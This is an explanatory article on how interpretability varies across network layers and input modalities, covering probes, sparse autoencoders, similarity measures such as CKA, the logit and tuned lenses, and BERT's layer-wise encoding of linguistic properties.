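# How interpretability varies across layers and modalities in deep neural networks

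## Layers, modalities and three meanings of "interpretable"

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, photograph or recording, into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (activations), combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the middle layers should represent, so interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. They often start from the idea that early layers handle perception, that late layers handle abstract or linguistic content, and that the linguistic part is easier to understand. Testing these claims requires being clear about what a layer is, what it means for a layer to "process language", and what "understand" means.

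### What a layer computes

A layer in a convolutional network slides a small set of weights along the input and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The speech model in *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) is a useful example because its input has only one dimension, time. Its first convolution covers 10 consecutive audio samples, then moves on by 5. The second covers 3 neighbouring outputs of the first, which together span 20 samples. Over the next five convolutions, the span grows to 40, 80, 160, 240 and 400 samples, the last of which is 25 milliseconds of sound. A deep layer in a convolutional network can therefore respond to larger patterns than a shallow one simply because of the network's architecture.

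Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, work differently. A transformer holds one vector for each position in a sequence, and each layer does two things to those vectors. Attention moves information between positions; then a small network, the MLP, transforms each position separately. Both results get added to what was already there. With $z$ for the vectors entering a layer and LN for a rescaling step:

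$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the original input vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Information added early stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a property found at layer 20 may have been computed by layer 3. The widening-view argument for convolutions also doesn't carry over to image transformers, because attention spans the whole image from the first layer, as Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*.

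To compare networks with different numbers of layers, researchers use relative depth, which runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. Layer $l$ of $L$ has a relative depth of $(l-1)/(L-1)$, so the 7th layer of 12 and the 14th of 26 are both roughly halfway. Papers can count the layers of the same model differently. Google DeepMind's report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives its 2-billion-parameter language model 26 layers, while *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 27, presumably because it counts the input vectors as a layer.

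### Tokens, patches and frames

A transformer takes a sequence of vectors as input, and the method of producing them depends on the modality (kind of input). For text, a tokenizer splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Gemma 2's list has about 256,000 entries, and in the 2B model each entry has its own vector of 2,304 numbers.

Images have no such list. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut each image into square patches, flatten the pixels of each patch and multiply them by a trained matrix. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches of side $P$ yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224-pixel square cut into 14-pixel patches gives 256. The network gets one extra position, the class token, which gathers information from the whole image and is used for the final classification.

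Sound enters the transformer as frames. In wav2vec 2.0, seven convolutional layers turn the waveform into one vector about every 20 milliseconds, and a transformer of 12 or 24 layers processes these vectors. A frame is much shorter than a typical word, and nothing marks where a word begins.

The missing list matters for interpretation because, unlike a token, an image patch doesn't come with a name. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024) gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", and nothing in the input determines which.

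### Where language and perception meet

The simplest arrangement uses a separate network for each modality. Gemma 2 takes only text, a plain vision transformer takes only images, and wav2vec 2.0 takes only sound. Here "the layers that process language" means every layer of the text model and no layer of the image model. Speech is harder to classify because its input is sound but its content is language. Comparing modalities then means comparing different networks, usually with different training objectives.

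Adapter models join two such networks. The running example comes from *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025), which uses the image half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. According to the CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), this half (ViT-L/14) has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. It turns an image into 256 vectors, excluding the class token. A trained matrix, the adapter, converts each vector from 1,024 numbers to the 2,304 that Gemma-2-2B takes as input. The resulting visual tokens go right after the marker that opens the sequence, followed by the words of the question.

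Venhoff and colleagues trained only the adapter, about 2.4 million weights, and froze everything else. This makes the model an unusually clean test case, because text alone had shaped the language model's 26 layers. It also makes the model fairly weak. On GQA, a test of questions about images, it got 39.6% right, against 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model of the same general design whose makers also trained the language model.

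An image patch in this model passes through 24 vision layers, the adapter and then 26 language-model layers. If these are counted as a single stack of 50 layers, the language model begins at relative depth 0.49. The language layers come later because the designers attached them after the vision encoder, so their position isn't a discovery about how networks organise themselves. A word in the same prompt skips the vision encoder, so layer 25 for the patch is layer 1 for the word. The vision layers aren't purely visual either, since captions shaped CLIP's image encoder during training.

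*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still describes fusion through a vision encoder as the dominant approach among models that answer in text, and gives Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 as examples.

In a mixed-token network, one transformer learns from text and images together, with no image encoder below it. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes two versions. Chameleon converts images into discrete tokens and joins them with text tokens in one sequence, while Fuyu-8B feeds in raw patches through a single projection. The models in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) also use a projection, with the same 14-pixel patches of a 224-pixel image as above. Every layer in these models handles both modalities, so if some layers specialise in language, that is an empirical finding rather than part of the design. A model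 may also separate the modalities within a layer. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes a transformer with separate MLPs for text and vision tokens at the same depth, though it is something of a hybrid because it keeps a frozen image encoder in front.

The literature's labels for these designs are unreliable. An and colleagues class LLaVA as "late fusion", while *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classes it as "early fusion". It is safer to describe which components feed into which.

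### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

The obvious thing to inspect inside a layer is the neuron, a single number in the layer's activations. In a transformer, the word properly refers to the numbers in the MLP, which applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Some papers also use it for the coordinates of the residual stream, as *Linguistic Minimal Pairs* does when it reports 2,304 "neurons per layer" for Gemma-2-2B. But Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is little reason to expect any single residual stream coordinate to mean something.

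MLP neurons are better candidates, but many are polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as firing for many unrelated features. A feature here is a property the network represents, and researchers usually assume it corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than to one neuron.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, including one that had to fit five features into two dimensions. Five directions spread evenly round a circle are 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, each neighbouring feature reads 0.31, which a threshold can remove. When features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their sum points exactly along feature 2, which reads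 0.62, while the two active features read 0.19 each. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. *Polytope Lens* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, since superposition may cause some polysemantic neurons without being the same thing.

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, in theoretical models, a single linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the width grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features, while a sparse optimization procedure can recover them with a width that grows linearly. A layer can therefore contain information that a simple linear readout can't recover.

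A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it encodes an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of strengths $c$, then rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each row of $M$ is one dictionary feature, a direction of length 1. Training minimises

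$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the active features.

A small example has two dimensions and three features: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. If $x = (-1.2, 1.6)$ and $b = 0$, then $Mx = (-1.2,\ 2,\ -0.56)$, so $c = (0, 2, 0)$ and $\hat{x} = x$. Two raw numbers that meant nothing separately can now be read as "feature 2, at strength 2". With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is $0 + 0.2 = 0.2$. Lowering the strength to 1.95 reduces the loss to $0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975$, so the penalty encourages sparsity but makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate.

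"Feature" now also means a direction learned by an SAE. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the network's own features, which are unknown, from the dictionary features produced by training the SAE. Researchers hope the two match, but a low loss does not prove that they do.

### Three questions about one layer

People who call a layer "interpretable" may mean any of three things. Decodability is how well a simple classifier (a probe) can recover some property from the layer's activations. Unit interpretability is how well a person or a judge model can describe what a neuron or feature responds to, as tested on new examples. Causal role is how changing the activations affects the output.

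A layer can be interpretable in one of these senses but not the others. Suppose a network takes photographs of road signs and outputs the speed limit. A probe on its fifth layer detects rain with 98% accuracy, but no neuron in that layer responds only to rain. The information is spread thinly across 400 neurons, each of which also responds to hedges, lorry wheels and many other things, so people who study any one of them can't predict how it will respond to the next photograph. Replacing the rain information with its average value changes none of the speed limits the network outputs. For rain, the layer scores high on decodability, low on unit interpretability and zero on causal role.

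One neuron in the same layer fires only for red rims. Anyone can predict when it fires, but deleting it doesn't change the answer because twenty other neurons carry the same signal. A probe for the speed limit barely beats chance at this layer, but replacing the layer's activations with those from another photograph changes the answer.

Something close to this happens in real networks. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. They ran it on an image with two shapes, saved the middle-layer activations at one shape's patch, and pasted them into the same patch during a run on an image with only that shape. The answer changed from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered little about the count from such patches in the middle layers. In the final layers, probes on shape patches passed 90% accuracy,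 but pasting the activations did not change the answer. Probes could also read the count from the class token by the middle layers, but the token controlled the answer only at the end.

The evidence is limited to one network and artificial pictures. The probes had only 750 training images, so some of the weak decoding may come from scarce data. That concern doesn't apply to the final layer, where decoding succeeded but the intervention still failed.

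A small text transformer behaves similarly. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes recovered the nesting depth of brackets, their distance in the nesting tree, and which bracket was due to be closed. Removing the depth and distance directions barely affected performance, while blocking attention to the bracket due to be closed sharply reduced it. These are different kinds of intervention, so their effects are not fully comparable.

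The gap also affects depth profiles, which plot a measurement from the first layer to the last. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports perfect probe accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, but intervening along the model's vision–language axis had its largest effect at layer 5. The probe's profile is flat, so it can't be used to locate that peak.

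### Two simple accounts

According to the depth account, the layers of a network progress from perceptual to abstract representations. The main argument for it is that later layers build on the output of earlier ones, so they can represent more complicated things. Cunningham and colleagues offer this as one reason the features they found in later layers were harder to explain automatically. But later layers don't necessarily use their capacity for abstraction, and the residual stream can carry perceptual detail through to the final layers. The account's predictions also depend on what is measured. For example, an abstract property might become easier to decode with depth while individual neurons get harder to describe.

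According to the language account, the language parts of a network are easier to interpret than the perceptual parts. A commenter on Joseph's post reasons that people have already used language to divide the world into pieces that suit them, so perception "filtered through language is by definition human interpretable". Joseph also mentions an intuition, which she calls unproven, that CLIP is easier to interpret than a plain vision transformer because captions are finer labels than class names.

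Another commenter suspects that language models are less transparent than they seem. On this view, much of their skill comes from useful categories that no human vocabulary contains, and researchers overlook these categories because they look for concepts they can already name. If so, a test that requires a description in words may be biased towards text.

In an adapter model, the two accounts are hard to tell apart because Gemma's layers differ from CLIP's in position, training data and training objective. If the upper half of that 50-layer stack proves easier to interpret, the reason could be depth, language, or the training objective, since Gemma learned to predict words and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions.

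## Reading what a layer contains: probes, similarity measures and lenses

To separate the effects of depth, language and training objective, researchers need methods that work the same way at every layer and, ideally, on every kind of input. Most published depth profiles come from linear probes, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*.

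### Linear probes

The procedure starts with a trained network whose weights stay frozen. Researchers run a labelled dataset through it, record the activations $h_k$ at layer $k$, and train a small classifier on them:

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, one per label. Only $W$ and $b$ change during training, and each layer gets its own pair. The probe's accuracy on unseen examples gives that layer's point on the depth profile.

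Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the classes of the ImageNet dataset. A probe on the pixels got 99% of the test photographs wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 77% after the eighth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last.

This improvement looks odd at first. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so the last layer can't contain more information about the class than the pixels did. What improves is the arrangement of the information, and a linear probe measures how convenient that arrangement is for a linear classifier. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a hex dump of an image file. The dump contains more information, but nobody could read it in time to run away. (In a transformer, a single position can still gain information from the others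 through attention.)

A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a property is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) treats the problem as one of statistical power and derives a threshold for when a null result is informative. Most of the methodological work, though, concerns the opposite error, where a high score doesn't reflect anything the network learned.

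### Random networks and random labels

One check is to probe the same architecture before training. Alain and Bengio tried this on a small network for handwritten digits and found that its random layers already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. An improvement in probe accuracy with depth can therefore come partly from the architecture.

Text models show a similar effect. ELMo, a 2018 language model, builds its word layer (layer 0) from spelling and has two recurrent layers above it that take in the rest of the sentence. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced all the weights above layer 0 with random matrices. A probe for parts of speech still reached 95.7% accuracy on layer 1, compared with 97.8% for the trained model.

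In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on the same network with random labels. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can succeed on this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

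The choice of probe greatly affects selectivity. On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real tags but made the probe much better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

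Hewitt and Liang then used the linear probe to compare ELMo's two upper layers with an untrained version. The control accuracies in the table for the untrained network and layer 2 were calculated by subtraction.

| Representation | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

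Layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy, but layer 2 scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity, so the preferred layer depends on the measure. Layer 2's entire advantage comes from the control task, where it scores 6.0 points lower. This shows that word identity is harder to read from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the layer 1 probe may therefore owe some of its accuracy to identifying words and assigning their usual tags. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

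The reversal also does not hold for every property. For dependency edges (which word each word attaches to grammatically), Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 is more selective with all probes, but in their table the simplest probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more basic objection to selectivity. It extracts linguistic properties by prompting a model instead of attaching a classifier. This method scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make the method the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control tasks assume the representation can't help with random labels, which may be false.

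### Description length

Voita and Titov replace accuracy with a measure of how much effort it takes to reach it. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations $x$, but only the sender has the $n$ labels $y$, each of which can take $K$ values. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels with a code that treats all $K$ values as equally likely. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with blocks that roughly double in size. The total cost in bits is

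$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $t_i$ marks the end of block $i$, $t_S = n$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A label to which the probe gives probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one to which it gives 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. A layer gets a short code if a probe can learn the property from few examples.

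This measure can rank tasks correctly when accuracy ranks them the wrong way round. On ELMo's layer 0, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones only 173, because the probe had to see far more examples to memorise the random tags.

The same kind of probe scored 97.5% on the real tags for layer 1 and 97.3% for layer 2, the two upper layers. Those accuracies are too close to rank, and in another comparison the order changed with the random seed. Selectivity again favoured layer 2, by 7.9 to 5.6, while description length favoured layer 1, with 96 kilobits against 115. A second version of the code, which encodes the probe's weights directly, also favoured layer 1, with 85 kilobits against 103.

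The disagreement makes sense because selectivity penalises a layer that keeps word identity easy to read, even though word identity helps with tagging. Description length measures only how easily a probe learns the tags, by whatever route. Layer 1 is therefore the better answer to where parts of speech are easiest to learn, while selectivity is more relevant to whether a probe is just looking up words.

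In recent work, the choice between raw fit and selectivity still affects which layers rank best. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, report that 30% of the best layers in their encoder models were in the last fifth of the layers when judged by raw fit, but only 7% were when judged by selectivity.

A probe can also pass a random-label check without tracking the property it was trained to predict. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), probes on Qwen language models were trained to predict whether a piece of reasoning was valid. They scored well on validation examples and passed the check, since retraining them on random labels brought accuracy down to chance. But on held-out cases where the model had been misled, the original probes fell to chance or below. Random labels test for memorisation, but detecting a probe's reliance on another property that usually accompanies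 validity requires test cases where only one of the two is present.

Some newer probes aren't trained on labels in the usual sense. Researchers average the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and use the difference between the averages as the probe's direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that the standard controls must be adapted for this method, since a large, flexible probe is no longer the main concern.

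### Removing a property to see whether behaviour changes

None of these controls shows whether the network uses what the probe found. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in BERT, a text transformer trained to fill in hidden words, by deleting the property the probe had found.

They first trained a linear probe for the property, then used projection to remove the directions given by the probe's weights from the activations. They repeated this, training each new probe on what was left, until no probe was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then ran the edited activations through the rest of the model to predict the word at each position.

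Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions, because any large deletion might do damage. In a second control, they supplied the true label again and retrained the output stage to check whether this repaired the damage.

With every word visible to the model, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly from its last layer. A probe on that layer identified coarse parts of speech with 92% accuracy. Removing this property meant deleting 264 directions, which cut word prediction to 62%, while deleting 264 random directions cut it only to 90%. Another probe identified whether a word starts a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this property left word prediction at 94%. Word prediction from the last layer therefore did not depend on phrase starts, even though they were easy to decode. Earlier layers might still have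 used them.

Elazar and colleagues also list dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction, but the evidence for these is weaker. Deleting the dependency-label information removed 738 of the 768 directions and left word-prediction accuracy at 7%, while deleting 738 random directions left it at 12%. Across the six properties, they found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and importance for prediction, though six is too few to rule one out.

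Their layer-by-layer results show why we can't tell where a model uses a property from how well probes decode it at each layer. With the target word hidden, deleting part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. With the words visible, probes scored above 80% at every layer, but deletion did the most harm at layer 11. This conflicts with the influential reading of BERT as a pipeline that handles parts of speech early.

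Part of the gap arises because the residual stream keeps early information readable at layers that don't use it. A layer may also use information that a linear probe cannot yet read.

Deletion has limits too. It removes a property only to the extent that linear probes can find it, and it may also remove correlated properties. Later layers can also rebuild what was deleted. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information at any of the first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. So even if an early deletion does little harm, the network may still have used the property.

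The deletion itself can fail. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, tried to remove information about phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) from HuBERT, a speech model similar to wav2vec 2.0, by subtracting, roughly, the average activation for each phoneme. At layer 9, a phoneme probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 28%, still well above the 12% it would get by always guessing the most common phoneme. On the output of the last convolution, accuracy rose from 46% to 78% after the subtraction. Running the probe again is therefore necessary to check that a deletion worked. Activation patching, the method Huang and Chang used on their shape-counting network, tests whether a network uses information without deleting anything.

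### Similarity between layers

Unlike probes, which examine one labelled property at a time, similarity measures compare whole layers, in the same network or in different ones, and need no labels. Running the same $n$ examples through both layers gives a matrix of activations $X$, with $n$ rows and one column per neuron of the first layer, and a matrix $Y$ for the second. The average of each column is then subtracted from its entries.

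Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ and the weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ that correlate most strongly across the examples. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with those before it. Researchers often average the correlations into a single score. Any reversible linear mixing of a layer's neurons leaves this score unchanged, which seems desirable because the next layer's weights could undo the mixing.

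But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that this makes CCA useless for wide layers. With 2,000 neurons and 1,000 images, some weighted sum of the neurons can usually reproduce any pattern over the images, so every such layer gets the same score. They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which starts from how similar each pair of examples is within each layer and then compares the two sets of similarities. In its linear form,

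$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{T}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{T}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by one number has no effect on it, but stretching some directions more than others does.

For example, take four inputs and a layer with two neurons, whose activations are $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. A second layer is identical except that its second neuron's activations are ten times as large. The CCA similarity between the layers is 1. The CKA numerator is $4^2 + 40^2 = 1616$, the denominator is about $5.66 \times 400 = 2263$, and the score is 0.71.

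Kornblith and colleagues defend this sensitivity to scale by arguing that networks trained from different random starts have similar strongest directions. In language models, however, the strongest directions can be a few outlier dimensions. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the variation in the activations, and that the change between layers looks smooth only when these are excluded. They used a different similarity score, but outlier dimensions could also cause a jump in a CKA profile.

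CKA doesn't fully solve the problem of wide layers either. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the standard version becomes unreliable when there are more neurons than examples, and that its score hardly changes when the data are shuffled so that the rows no longer match. In comparisons with brain scans, it made many network layers look about equally brain-like, and a debiased version showed this was an error. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that a popular corrected version is also biased when researchers record only some of a system's neurons. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) gets more accurate comparisons from small recordings by dropping the normalisation.

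A low CKA score is also ambiguous. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity of layers of different types, a concern for any comparison of a convolutional network with a transformer.

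### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model produces its next-word prediction by multiplying the last residual stream vector by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the same step to an earlier vector $h_\ell$. Belrose and colleagues set out the difference. If $F_k$ is the update that layer $k$ adds and LN is the rescaling step, the model and the lens compute

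$$\text{model: } \mathrm{LN}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(h_k)\Big] W_U, \qquad \text{lens: } \mathrm{LN}[h_\ell]\, W_U.$$

The logit lens produces a ranked list of words at each layer without training a probe. But it sets every update from later layers to zero. This omits almost everything near the start of the network, very little near the end, and nothing after the last layer, where the lens agrees with the model by construction. These omissions are the main reason the logit lens favours late layers.

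Suppose an intermediate vector gives "cat" a score of 2 and "dog" a score of 4, and the later layers add 5 to "cat" on every input (ignoring the rescaling). The model predicts "cat", but the lens shows "dog" because it skips the later layers. Activations also drift with depth, so an earlier layer may represent the same property along different directions, and $W_U$ fits only the final layer's directions. An early layer may therefore represent information consistently even when the lens produces gibberish.

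For GPT-Neo-2.7B, a 32-layer model, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21. They also found that, at most layers, the lens's average word frequencies differed from those of the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits. The same gap between a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size was 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often just the current input word.

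Their tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the missing updates (the 5 points for "cat"), and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates between the two layers' directions. Training makes the lens's output match the model's final output as closely as possible, so it needs no human labels. The lens's predictions were more accurate and much less biased, and on the same GPT-Neo text they were readable well before layer 21.

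The tuned lens is still a probe trained with the model's own answer as its label, so it could pick up early clues that only correlate with that answer. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by deleting the directions that most influenced the lens, and found that these tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model too. Still, an early correct reading shows only that a linear map can predict the final answer from that layer, not that the answer is already fixed there. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) groups both lenses with linear probes and calls the results largely descriptive.

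### Which instruments work on images and sound

CCA and CKA work across modalities without modification, since they require only the same examples in both layers. To compare an image model with a text model, researchers can treat each picture and its caption as one example. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists CKA among the most widely used measures for such comparisons.

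Linear probes also use the same formula in every modality, but the labels differ. An ImageNet photograph has one label for the whole picture, whereas a part-of-speech tag belongs to a single word. For speech, each 20-millisecond frame has to be matched to a sound and a word. Huo and Dunbar had these alignments for a standard English dataset, but note that they are usually unavailable. A difference between the profiles of two modalities may therefore reflect easier labels in one of them. Amnesic probing also depends on the labels, and it generally deletes more directions when there are more classes.

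Hewitt and Liang's control task needs a vocabulary, because the same words must appear in both the training and test data, and image patches almost never repeat exactly. Researchers can shuffle the labels of whole images instead, but no probe could predict random labels for new images, so this tests for overfitting rather than reliance on input identity. In speech, aligned words could serve as the vocabulary. Description length works with any labels. However, Voita and Titov mention earlier image experiments in which the version that counts the probe's weights compressed poorly, so the block-by-block code is the safer choice for images.

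Of these methods, the logit lens depends most on text. An image classifier also has a final matrix, but its outputs correspond to class names, and the self-supervised version of wav2vec 2.0 has no output list of words. In an adapter model like Venhoff and colleagues', visual tokens pass through the language model's layers, so the lens returns words for them. But the frozen model was not trained to make the vector at an image position correspond to a word for that patch, which is one reason for alternatives such as LatentLens.

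## What text models encode at each depth

Before neural networks became standard, language software usually worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, a second parsed the grammar, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) argued in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that training had produced the same steps, in the same order, inside BERT. This is probably the most influential version of the depth account for text.

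### The pipeline in BERT

Tenney and colleagues froze BERT and trained probes on eight labelling tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe received only the vectors of the words it labelled, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

They didn't train a separate probe on each layer. Instead, the probe for a task received a weighted mix of all the layers. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for word $i$ at layer $\ell$, the probe's input was

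$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)},$$

where $\gamma$ is an overall scale and the weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and sum to 1. Training set the weights along with the probe. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$$

Their second statistic uses a series of probes, the first with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in score when layer $\ell$ becomes available, the expected layer is

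$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

An invented network with four layers above the word vectors shows how the two can differ on one task.

| Layer | Mixing weight | Score using layers up to this one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 60 | – |
| 1 | 0.10 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 84 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 86 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 90 | 4 |

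The centre of gravity is $0.10 + 0.30 + 0.90 + 1.60 = 2.9$. The expected layer is $(20 + 8 + 6 + 16)/30 \approx 1.7$. Layer 1 accounts for 20 of the 30 points gained over layer 0, but the probe with access to all layers puts most of its weight on layers 3 and 4.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came first by both statistics, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The general order was the same in the 12-layer version. But for many tasks the two statistics pointed to different layers, with the largest gains in layers 1 to 7 and the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to shortcuts, since shallow statistical patterns are enough to guess many of the answers.

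If that's right, the expected layer depends on how many easy examples the test set contains. Removing most of the easy sentences from the invented test set, so that the gain at layer 1 is 5 points instead of 20, raises the expected layer from 1.7 to 2.3, although the network hasn't changed. Named entity labelling (identifying a phrase as a person, place or organisation) is a real example. Its expected layer is low because many entities need little context to label, yet its mixing weights are slightly greater for the high layers.

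The centre of gravity has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show whether the weights are spread out or concentrated. Equal weights on all 25 layers, counting layer 0, give a centre of 12, the same as putting all the weight on layer 12. Tenney and colleagues found nearly equal weights for two of the semantic tasks, so a centre near the middle gives almost no information about where BERT represents those properties. They describe syntactic information as easier to localise and semantic information as spread across the network, which fits poorly with a pipeline whose last stages are in the top layers.

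Individual sentences could also break the classical order, in which entity type comes before semantic role. In a sports report that said a player "smoked toronto", probes on early layers labelled Toronto as a city. The label changed to an organisation, meaning the team, after later layers had identified Toronto as the thing being smoked.

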